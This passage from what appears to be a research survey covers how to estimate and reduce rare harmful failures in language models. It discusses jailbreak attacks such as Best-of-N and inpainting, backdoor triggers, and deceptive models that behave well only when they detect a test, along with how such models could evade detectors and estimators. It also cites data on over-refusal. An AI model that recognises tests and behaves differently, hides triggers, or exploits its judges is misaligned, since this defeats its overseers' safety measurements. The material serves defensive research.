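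Suppose μ_p is 10⁻¹². A billion inputs from p would produce 0.001 failures on average. If K is a million, the failure probability in deployment could be as high as 10⁻⁶, and a billion deployment inputs could produce up to 1,000 failures on average. Deployment reaches this upper bound only if every failing input is a million times more common there than under p.

K can be far larger than a million. A particular 50-token prompt might have probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under p. If it works as a jailbreak and users paste it into one message in a million, K is 10⁴⁴. To guarantee a deployment rate below 10⁻⁹, the tester would need μ_p to be below 10⁻⁵³. That is less than the prompt's own probability, so the tester would in effect have to prove that this prompt never causes a failure.

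Comparing kinds of request instead of exact strings gives a much smaller K. If questions about poisons make up one request in a million under p and one in 10,000 in deployment, K for that kind is 100. This version of the bound assumes that the model fails equally often on each kind of request under both distributions, which is doubtful if the exact wording affects whether it fails.

### The same request in other words

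Angell and colleagues tested how much the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them jailbreaks, and used importance sampling to estimate that probability for each version. The table shows two of the requests, one about spreading xenophobic attitudes and one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

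| Model | Xenophobia, original | Xenophobia, worst rewrite | Gender, original | Gender, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 0 | 0.14 |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates would tend to exceed the original's even if wording made no difference. But ordinary sampling shows that the effect is real. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests. With the original wording, 11% of the requests got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, and with the worst rewrite 61% did. The figure rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

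Some rewrites changed the meaning slightly. In one request, a customer wants to dispute a card charge to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewrite leaves out the trick. But users also vary in how innocently they phrase the same request, so the failure probability for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will handle the request in general.

Angell and colleagues then asked whether estimates for some queries could predict the risk from others. If G(τ) is the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

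1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of queries have more than a 10% chance of harm, 100 new queries will include at least one of them about 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues estimated G from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and predictions from that estimate closely matched the other 70%.

This is an easy test because the split was by rewrite rather than by request. The 30% included, on average, seven or eight rewrites of each request, so nearly all the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the sample. Keeping all the rewrites of a request together would better test how the formula does on new topics. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest value in the sample, so it can't predict a query worse than the worst one seen.

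### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues developed a method that extrapolates beyond the worst query in the sample. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. In most tests, the failure was one particular harmful sentence. They could compute its probability from the tested model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers. The forecast takes four steps:

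1. Measure the elicitation probability pᵢ of each query in a small sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ), which rises with pᵢ.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off ψ, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

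The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, log S becomes nearly linear far enough into the tail.

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The line then reaches −1 at one in 10,000 and −0.5 at one in 100,000, so the forecast elicitation probability of the worst query is 6.6% among 10,000 queries and 19% among 100,000.

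Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, which suggests that some of the other forecasts were very far off. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries did worse than their straight-line fit, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also gave forecasts that were too low, the more worrying error for a developer, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

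Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten when predicting the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be the harmful sentence.

A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a keyword for the substance, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. The forecasts were right in three of four cases about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. This check is crude, since a warning not to mix bleach with anything would also count. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead of the fixed sentence, which would let the forecast cover harmful answers in general.

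The method needs only a sample of queries, not their probabilities, so a developer could apply it to real traffic. But it assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. In the experiments, all the queries came from a single model given the same instructions, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

It also assumes that the worst queries lie on the same line as the ten highest scores. If one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that always works and no other query comes close, a sample of 1,000 will miss the trigger 98% of the time, and the fitted line will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts at most three powers of ten beyond the sample size, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend six powers of ten.

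### Distributions wide enough for anything

A deceptive model, which behaves well only when it suspects a test, would break the assumption that deployment resembles testing. To detect one, Wu and Hilton propose an original distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. K is then always finite, so a low enough μ_p would rule out frequent failures in deployment.

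Mark Xu, writing for the Alignment Research Center, suggests widening the distribution by adding noise to the training data. The extreme case is the uniform distribution over all inputs, which is certain to include a catastrophic input if there is one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each 50-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵ under that distribution. A model that fails on one prompt would therefore have almost the same failure probability as a model that never fails, even if users often sent that prompt. Xu also concedes that catastrophic inputs found in random noise may look nothing like the ones users send.

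A tester could have other AI systems rewrite training inputs or try to write catastrophic ones. This makes realistic inputs far more probable, which reduces K for them, but the distribution may no longer include every possible input.

Neither approach deals with inputs that the model expects to see after release but testers can't construct. Xu's examples are the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model thinks someone will eventually solve, and a prediction about the future that the model makes from obscure sociological principles. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write "it is 2032" in a prompt, but can't supply the news from the years in between, which the model might look for as confirmation.

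Suppose the trigger is a prime factor of a particular 2,048-bit number. A random guess of the right length would hit it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The wide distribution includes the trigger, but a perfect estimate of μ_p would be almost zero. But once somebody published the factors, anyone could set off the failure. Xu concludes that an estimator would have to account for any information the model itself has about its future inputs.

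### Inputs that look like tests

A model doesn't need such an elaborate trigger if it can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

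The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from each of the three companies, the newest scored highest, with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. The scores depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts. Those transcripts came from public collections that may not match any company's actual traffic.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but it could hide its awareness by deliberately giving wrong answers.

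A model's text may not reveal whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate tests from real conversations using the models' activations, yet in over 93.9% of samples from each of six models, the text gave no sign that the model recognised a test. The classifiers may have detected differences in subject or style, since all the test examples came from one benchmark and all the real ones from WildChat.

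A model's ability to recognise tests matters for estimation because the model may behave well on every input that looks artificial. Suppose it misbehaves one time in 1,000 when it takes a request to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of the tester's inputs, μ_p is 10⁻⁵. If it mistakes only 5% of real requests for tests, its failure probability in deployment is 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 95 times higher. Importance weights can't correct this difference, because 10⁻⁵ is the correct failure probability for the tester's inputs. If the model recognises all of them, μ_p is zero and the transfer bound doesn't apply, because p gives the failing inputs no probability.

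The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences. They measured only how well models recognise tests, not whether the models act on that recognition.

More realistic inputs reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly identified tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When they replayed real conversations, the model suspected a test at nearly the same rate as in live traffic. However, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model that knows how people use it has good reason to suspect that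 such a task is a test, even if the details are realistic.

### When the detector is wrong

The failure detector can distort the estimate even if the tester's inputs match deployment perfectly. Suppose a model truly fails with probability 10⁻⁸, and the detector catches every failure but also flags one harmless answer in 100,000. The probability that the detector returns 1 is then

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁵,

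about 1,000 times the true failure rate. If the developer made the model twice as safe, the estimate would fall by only 0.05%. Missed failures do much less damage here, since a detector that overlooked half of them at random would only halve the true part of the estimate.

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 10⁻⁸, a tester would need about 300 million harmless answers with no false alarms, and a better method than the detector to confirm that the answers were harmless.

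Shifting the distribution doesn't help, because it makes whatever the detector flags more common. In this example, even with the ideal distribution q*, 999 of every 1,000 samples would be false alarms. People could read the flagged answers and keep only the real failures, but they would have to read about 100,000 to find 100.

A search can be even worse, because it moves towards whatever inputs trigger the detector most easily. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 answers to harmful requests, all flagged by one judge model and then labelled by people. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful answers from the harmless ones. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that a judge would easily get right, so the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers is probably much higher. But flagged answers determine the estimate, and Angell and colleagues identified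 harmful answers with the same judge that flagged this sample.

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in a prompt, tries it up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. Answers that people rated as harmful also didn't clearly become more common as the attacks ran longer, which suggests that much of the extra effort went into exploiting the judge's errors.

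Using several judges helps less than it might seem because they tend to make the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, three of the four were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. That correction doesn't work for a weighted estimate. In the earlier example, one refusal wrongly marked as harmful added 0.002 to an estimate that should have been 10⁻⁷. The judge's precision was about 99.8%, so multiplying by it would barely change the estimate.

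Wu and Hilton recommend defining catastrophe strictly enough that a model couldn't meet the definition by accident. This is especially important with a wide distribution, which contains many strange inputs that could confuse a detector. Xu notes that if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate can't distinguish that model from a harmless one.

Missed failures are a serious problem when they aren't random. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* points out that a model smarter than its detector could make a catastrophic output look safe. Xu's method of exposing deceptive models still works if the detector has only a small chance of catching each catastrophe. But if the model can identify a harmful action that the detector can never recognise, it can take that action every time and still have an estimated failure probability of zero.

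## Training a model to lower the estimated probability

Wu and Hilton suggest training a model directly to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can adjust the parameters to reduce it. They point out that with importance sampling this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them.

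### The gradient of the estimate

Let f(x) be the model's chance of failing on input x. Sampling from a shifted distribution q gives

μ = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)].

Changing the model's parameters changes f but not p, and the trainer holds q fixed during each step, so the gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇μ = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · ∇f(x)].

A training step therefore draws inputs from q, computes the gradient of the failure probability on each one with respect to the model's parameters, averages these gradients using the importance weights, and moves the parameters against the average. Inputs on which the model never fails contribute nothing, because f is already at its minimum there.

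The formula works only if f varies smoothly. At temperature zero, with a detector that returns 0 or 1, f jumps between the two values and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Trainers then replace f with a smoother function, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer.

If the prompt is fixed and the model samples its answer y, μ is the sum of p(y)F(y), where p now depends on the parameters. Since ∇p = p∇log p, dividing the gradient by μ gives

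∇log μ = Σ [p(y)F(y)/μ] · ∇log p(y) = E_q*[∇log p(y)].

To lower log μ, the trainer draws failures from the ideal shifted distribution q*, which keeps them in their original proportions, and makes each one less likely. An altered copy of the model can supply the failures, with weights to correct their proportions, but the trainer must recompute the weights whenever the model changes.

Using log μ also keeps the gradient from becoming too small. When μ is 10⁻⁶, the gradient of μ is a million times smaller than that of log μ, and would have almost no effect next to the gradients from the rest of the model's training.

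### With or without the weights

Adversarial training usually drops the importance weights and follows E_q[∇f], the gradient of the hit rate, so it lowers the chance of failure under q.

In the example of the model with two kinds of failure, A has probability 10⁻⁷ and B has probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the red team's attempts produce A 45% of the time and B 5% of the time. If there is only enough training to remove one kind, removing A would cut the hit rate from 50% to 5% but lower μ by only 10%, while removing B would cut the hit rate only to 45% but lower μ by 90%. Unweighted training favours removing A, and weighted training favours removing B.

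If training can remove both failures, the weight each objective gives them matters much less, because a model that never fails minimizes both objectives. The choice of objective matters when training stops early, or when fixing one failure makes the model less useful or causes another failure.

Weighted training makes sense when the developer knows the original distribution, cares about ordinary use, and considers the failures about equally harmful. It is a poor defence against attackers, because a jailbreak with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under p gets practically no weight, even if thousands of users will paste it once somebody publishes it. Training has to be unweighted when p(x)/q(x) can't be computed, as with prompts written by people. Weights can also make training erratic, because one failure with a huge weight may determine almost the whole step.

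### A game between search and training

Adversarial training can also be set up as a game. One player chooses the distribution to make failure as likely as possible, and the other trains the model to make it as unlikely as possible:

min over the model, max over q, of Σ q(x)f(x).

With no restriction on q, the first player puts all the probability on the single worst input. Subtracting a penalty T · KL(q‖p) prevents this. The best q is then the exponential tilt described earlier, with f as the score, and the model's objective becomes

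T log Σ p(x) exp(f(x)/T).

At a high temperature T, this is close to μ, and as T approaches zero, it approaches the failure chance of the worst input. For example, suppose the model always fails on a set of inputs with total probability 10⁻⁶ and never fails otherwise. Those inputs make up 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ of the tilted distribution at T = 1 and 99.8% at T = 0.05.

The gradient of this objective is the average of ∇f under the tilt, with no importance weights. So dropping the weights is exactly right for a trainer who wants something between average and worst-case performance, as long as they recompute the tilt as the model changes.

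In Mark Xu's example for the Alignment Research Center, the first player can choose only normal distributions over the model's inputs, which are treated as lists of numbers. An estimator approximates the activations at each layer by another normal distribution with the right mean and covariance, then estimates the chance that the detector returns 1. The first player chooses the mean and covariance of the inputs to maximise this estimate, and the second player trains the model to minimise it.

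Neither player needs to find an input that causes a failure. Suppose the model fails when one activation exceeds 5, and that activation has a standard normal distribution. A thousand samples would almost certainly contain no failures, so the trainer would have none to learn from. The normal formula still gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the trainer can use its gradient to lower that estimate. Changing the model so that failure requires a value of 6 lowers it to 10⁻⁹. The covariance of the first player's distribution would need a minimum size. Otherwise, the distribution could shrink to a single point, and the game would become a search for one bad input. Training might also lower the estimate by exploiting errors in the approximation instead of making the model safer.

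### Estimating again after training

Errors in the estimate are also a problem for sampling methods, because training removes the failures in the sample and may leave the others.

Suppose q covers A and B well but misses a third kind of failure, C, with probability 10⁻⁸. Before training, the estimate is 10⁻⁶ and the true value is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, a negligible error of 1%. Training then makes A and B a thousand times rarer and leaves C unchanged. The estimate from the old q is now 10⁻⁹, but the true value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, because C's share of the failures has risen from 1% to 91%. The developer would report a thousandfold improvement, but the real improvement would be about 92-fold.

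Drawing new samples from the old q shows whether the model merely memorised its training examples, but it doesn't find C. The developer has to search again, preferably in a different way. A reasonable protocol is:

1. Fix the original distribution and the failure detector before training, and set aside at least one search method that will play no part in it.
2. Estimate μ, and record how well the set-aside method does against the untrained model.
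3. Train in small batches, searching the current model for new failures before each one.
4. After training, search the final model from scratch, build a new shifted distribution, and estimate μ from fresh samples.
5. Run the set-aside search, use the failures it finds to check q's coverage as described earlier, and widen q if necessary.
6. Check that the model still does its ordinary work, since a model that refuses everything would pass every other step.

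If the developer then trains on the failures from step 5, the search method that found them is no longer independent, so the next round needs another one.

### Harder to attack, but no safer in ordinary use

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured both the effort needed to find a failure and the failure rate on ordinary inputs. Their system continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier was supposed to discard any continuation in which somebody got hurt. A failure was any such continuation that the classifier let through.

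After the classifier was trained on ordinary examples, its training data was expanded to include failures that contractors had written by hand, GPT-3's paraphrases of them, and failures that contractors had found with an editing tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
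| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The contractors found half as many failures per hour as before, while the ordinary failure rate showed no change. But two misses are too few to rule out a change. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the true rate could have fallen or risen several-fold without the test detecting it. The researchers labelled 100,033 continuations to get these figures, and suggested that staged sampling like that of Webb and colleagues might measure such low rates more precisely.

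Redwood Research, which ran the project, gave a less favourable account a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). A team member had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the continuation through. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, such as an indirect mention of a past injury, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones.

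Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the attacks without improving much elsewhere. Contractors often reused a few simple tricks, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. Redwood recommended retraining on many small batches of new attacks, so that old tricks would stop working and contractors would have to find other kinds of failure.

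### Training a second model to find bad answers

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It usually samples answers from the current model and makes the low-scoring ones less likely. As the model improves, its worst answers stop appearing in the samples, so training no longer lowers their probability directly.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that trains a second language model to keep producing bad answers. The second model's target is the main model's current distribution tilted toward low scores, p(y)exp(−βr(y)), where r is the score from a reward model and β sets the strength of the tilt. The training objective heavily penalises missing any part of the target, so that the second model covers as many kinds of bad answer as possible. RePULSe weights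 the second model's answers to match the target and lowers their probability under the main model, alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

If the target were the distribution of failures, this extra step would follow the gradient of log μ derived above, separately for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a target of that kind, made up only of answers scoring below a threshold, and it did worse. They suspect this was partly because the second model has nothing to learn from when no sample falls below the threshold.

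In the simplest test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a failure was any completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Completions this short made it possible to calculate the failure probability exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. Because the probabilities are exact, missed failures can't explain the difference.

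The larger tests used models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, with answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens. Models trained with RePULSe generally gave fewer very low-scoring answers for a given average reward, particularly when such answers were already rare. RePULSe achieved this with half as many updates to the main model, because the second model used the rest of the sampling budget. A version that looked for bad answers in the main model's own samples did less well, so the second model seems to be worth the samples it uses.

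These results provide little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. For the larger model, each test counted failures among only 10,000 answers. The same reward model supplied the training signal and judged the results, so any bad answers it fails to recognize would be missed in both training and testing. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use on a model that gives very few bad answers to begin with, since the second model would have little to learn from. Most developers who need rare-event methods have models like this.

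### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a failing prompt by changing the model's activations directly. Call the lower layers h and the upper layers g. For a prompt x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer y′, the trainer first looks for the change δ that minimises

L(g(h(x) + δ), y′), with the length of δ at most ε.

The loss L falls as the model gives the answer a higher probability, so this δ pushes the model toward the harmful answer. Activations are continuous, so the trainer can find δ with ordinary gradient steps, shrinking it whenever it exceeds the limit. The trainer then keeps δ in place and adjusts the parameters to make the safe answer more likely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 gradient steps to find δ and keeps its length below 6.

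ARC interprets this as a form of importance sampling over activations, with a normal distribution as the original distribution and the temperature set to zero, which means the first player picks the worst point within a fixed distance. The method can reach failures for which nobody has found a prompt, but some of the activations it trains on may not correspond to any text, and it doesn't estimate μ.

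Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers at once in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. With Llama 3 8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also perturbed the activations and the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The success rate of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack fell from 3.9% to 0.9%, and the success rate of an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. On Llama 2 7B, the combined method did about as well as or better than training on text attacks, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

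They also tested five models with backdoors, trigger phrases that switch on harmful behaviour. Finding an arbitrary phrase by searching is nearly impossible, and the trainers didn't know the phrases, but they had examples of harmful answers. A reward model scored how safe the answers were. With the trigger "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, one model's score rose from −7.0 to −1.3 after ordinary preference training and to 2.8 with latent adversarial training. Without the trigger it was 3.9. In the least successful case, the score with the trigger rose only from −4.6 to 0.

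Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which adversarial training on prompts sometimes strengthened a backdoor. That backdoor made the model misbehave when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. In such a case, a developer who estimated μ from the training prompts could see the estimate fall while the model became more dangerous.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that finding δ takes about two thirds of the computation in a typical set-up with eight gradient steps. To reduce this computation, they find δ on a trimmed copy of the model and then train only a small correction to the activations. For models used as classifiers, this cut the computation per step by an average of 29.6% while training 0.0118% of the parameters, with a moderate loss of robustness. Correcting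 only the last token's activations worked badly, because the attack could still affect the output through earlier tokens.

### Attacks that training did not include

Wu and Hilton say that robustness to one search method generally transfers weakly to another. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) show in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the transfer can also be uneven. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 kinds of harmful request. One of the attacks, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker supplies the harmful answer, and the diffusion model fills in a prompt that might have led to it. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

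| Trained on | Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Perturbed activations | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Inpainting prompts | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Inpainting prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Latent adversarial training (third row) transferred very well to the random edits of Best-of-N but hardly at all to inpainting. A developer who tested with only the first two attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. Training only on inpainting prompts had the opposite weakness, and Best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time.

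Hu and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that perturbations protect the model near each training prompt, but a small, fixed set of prompts leaves most of natural language uncovered. Generating new prompts covers more of it but doesn't address the worst case near each one. Their method, in the last row, addresses both problems and has by far the lowest overall success rate. However, inpainting isn't a held-out test for that method, so the 32% result doesn't show how the model would do against a new kind of natural-sounding prompt.

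Some of the improvement may also come from the model refusing more often. On XSTest, a set of questions used to detect excessive refusals, the untrained model scored 0.66 for compliance, and the adversarially trained versions in the table scored between 0.44 and 0.54.

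## Estimating when no failing input can be found

Some failures can't be found by any practical search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into a string of 256 bits. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given hash. If the failure is one particular output, a search would need about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts to cause it, so importance sampling will estimate its probability as zero.

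The probability is still easy to estimate. If the hash behaves like a random function, each output has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token prompts. Roughly 10¹⁵⁸ of them should produce the chosen output, even though nobody could find one.

A deceptive model could misbehave only when the hash of its input begins with 100 zero bits. A red team would never see this happen, but a tester who understood the mechanism could estimate that a random input would trigger it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Hilton hopes that methods that look inside a model could find such a trigger, so that developers could remove it.

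### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton propose activation extrapolation as an alternative to searching for failing inputs. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, none of which has to cause a failure. The tester then fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure.

Their baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It treats this gap as normally distributed and estimates the probability that it closes. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, it must fall six standard deviations below its average to close, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. A standard deviation of 2.2 would make the probability 25 times higher, so a small error in the fit can change the estimate greatly. The assumption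 of a normal distribution is also doubtful, since Hilton says the team's normal model of the logits did not capture the tails well.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) drops the normal shape and assumes independence instead:

1. Run n ordinary inputs and store the last layer's activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
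3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target token, and call its direction d.
4. Split each activation into a part a that lies along d and a part b that contains everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations, and report the share that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest estimate above zero is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For any given b, the values of a that produce the token form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's once and count how many fall inside each interval instead of checking every combination.

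Recombining helps most when both parts contribute equally to the failure, because each then has to be only moderately unusual. For two normally distributed parts, Wu and Hilton calculate that QLD needs around μ^(−1/2) samples to return a positive estimate consistently. At μ = 10⁻⁹ that is about 32,000, compared with a billion for naive sampling. If b matters twice as much as a, the number rises to around 100,000, and if only a matters, QLD does no better than naive sampling. The choice of d therefore matters, because a has one dimension and b has 511.

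The rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other. Suppose a failure requires both a and b to be large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. QLD will estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if no input makes both large, to 10⁻⁴, if the same inputs make both large.

The table shows Wu and Hilton's average Itakura–Saito losses, after the fitted correction, for these methods and their two importance-sampling methods.

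| Layers | Best constant | Gaussian Logit Difference | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

QLD beat both importance-sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution (Spanish tokens on the one-layer model). Using many more samples improved its estimates, but they levelled off while still worse than those from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption, because any error from an uneven split should disappear as the sample grows. However, QLD can use one set of activations for all 256 target tokens, whereas importance sampling has to be rerun for each.

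Under Parulekar and Liu's loss with α = 1.5, however, QLD beat both importance-sampling methods. QLD's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens.

### Following a distribution through the layers

Layer-by-layer modelling uses all of the model's layers, as in Xu's training game with normal distributions, whereas QLD uses only the last. ARC describes the method in Xu's post on tail risk. The estimator treats the model and the failure detector as one long network that outputs 0 or 1, and derives an approximate distribution for each layer's activations from the previous layer's distribution. The estimated probability of failure is the probability it assigns to an output of 1.

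Each approximation can distort the tail. For example, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. If a value has a standard normal distribution before the ReLU, it has a probability of 0.00135 of exceeding 3 afterwards. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the ReLU's output gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, some 320 times too low. The next layer adds up many such outputs, and their sum is closer to normal, but mainly near the centre of the distribution.

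ARC also considers describing each layer as a sum of independent features. A program that learns these features by fitting typical activations may miss important ones. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which could be very informative about the chance of catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. What the program should fit instead is an open question.

ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for two reasons. The first is that it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose a function h returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern simple enough for the estimator to use. The first layer outputs x and h(x). The second computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. But the estimator treats the two results as independent coin flips, so it estimates the probability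 of a match as 0.5 when it is actually 1. If a network ran 30 such checks with different functions and misbehaved when all of them passed, it would always misbehave, but the estimated probability would be about 10⁻⁹.

A deceptive model might well contain something similar. One commenter on the post imagined a model that waits for news that someone has factored a particular large number, then runs several checks to confirm it. If the news were real, all the checks would pass together. An estimator that treated the checks as independent would multiply their probabilities, and its error would grow exponentially with the number of checks.

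ARC's remedy for the coin-flip example is to account for both layers' dependence on the same value. This requires modelling all the layers together, which leads to the second problem. If the combined distribution includes sets of activations that no input could produce, a network that checks its own consistency will sometimes seem to fail those checks, and the estimate could be arbitrarily wrong. A distribution limited to activations that some input does produce is in effect a distribution over inputs, so its estimate can be above zero only if one of those inputs fails.

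That second restriction rules out some sensible guesses. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all N inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of its failure probability is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to real inputs would generally have to estimate zero, because it can't establish that a failing input exists. ARC suggests working instead with summary properties such as means and covariances, which might contradict one another without anyone noticing.

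### Why no estimator can always be accurate

Computer scientists have good reason to think that no practical method can estimate some of these probabilities. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false or x₄ is true". Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is famously hard, and experts widely believe that even approximating the number of such assignments is infeasible. A model could misbehave exactly when its input satisfies a certain formula, and its failure probability on random inputs would then be the share of assignments that satisfy that formula.

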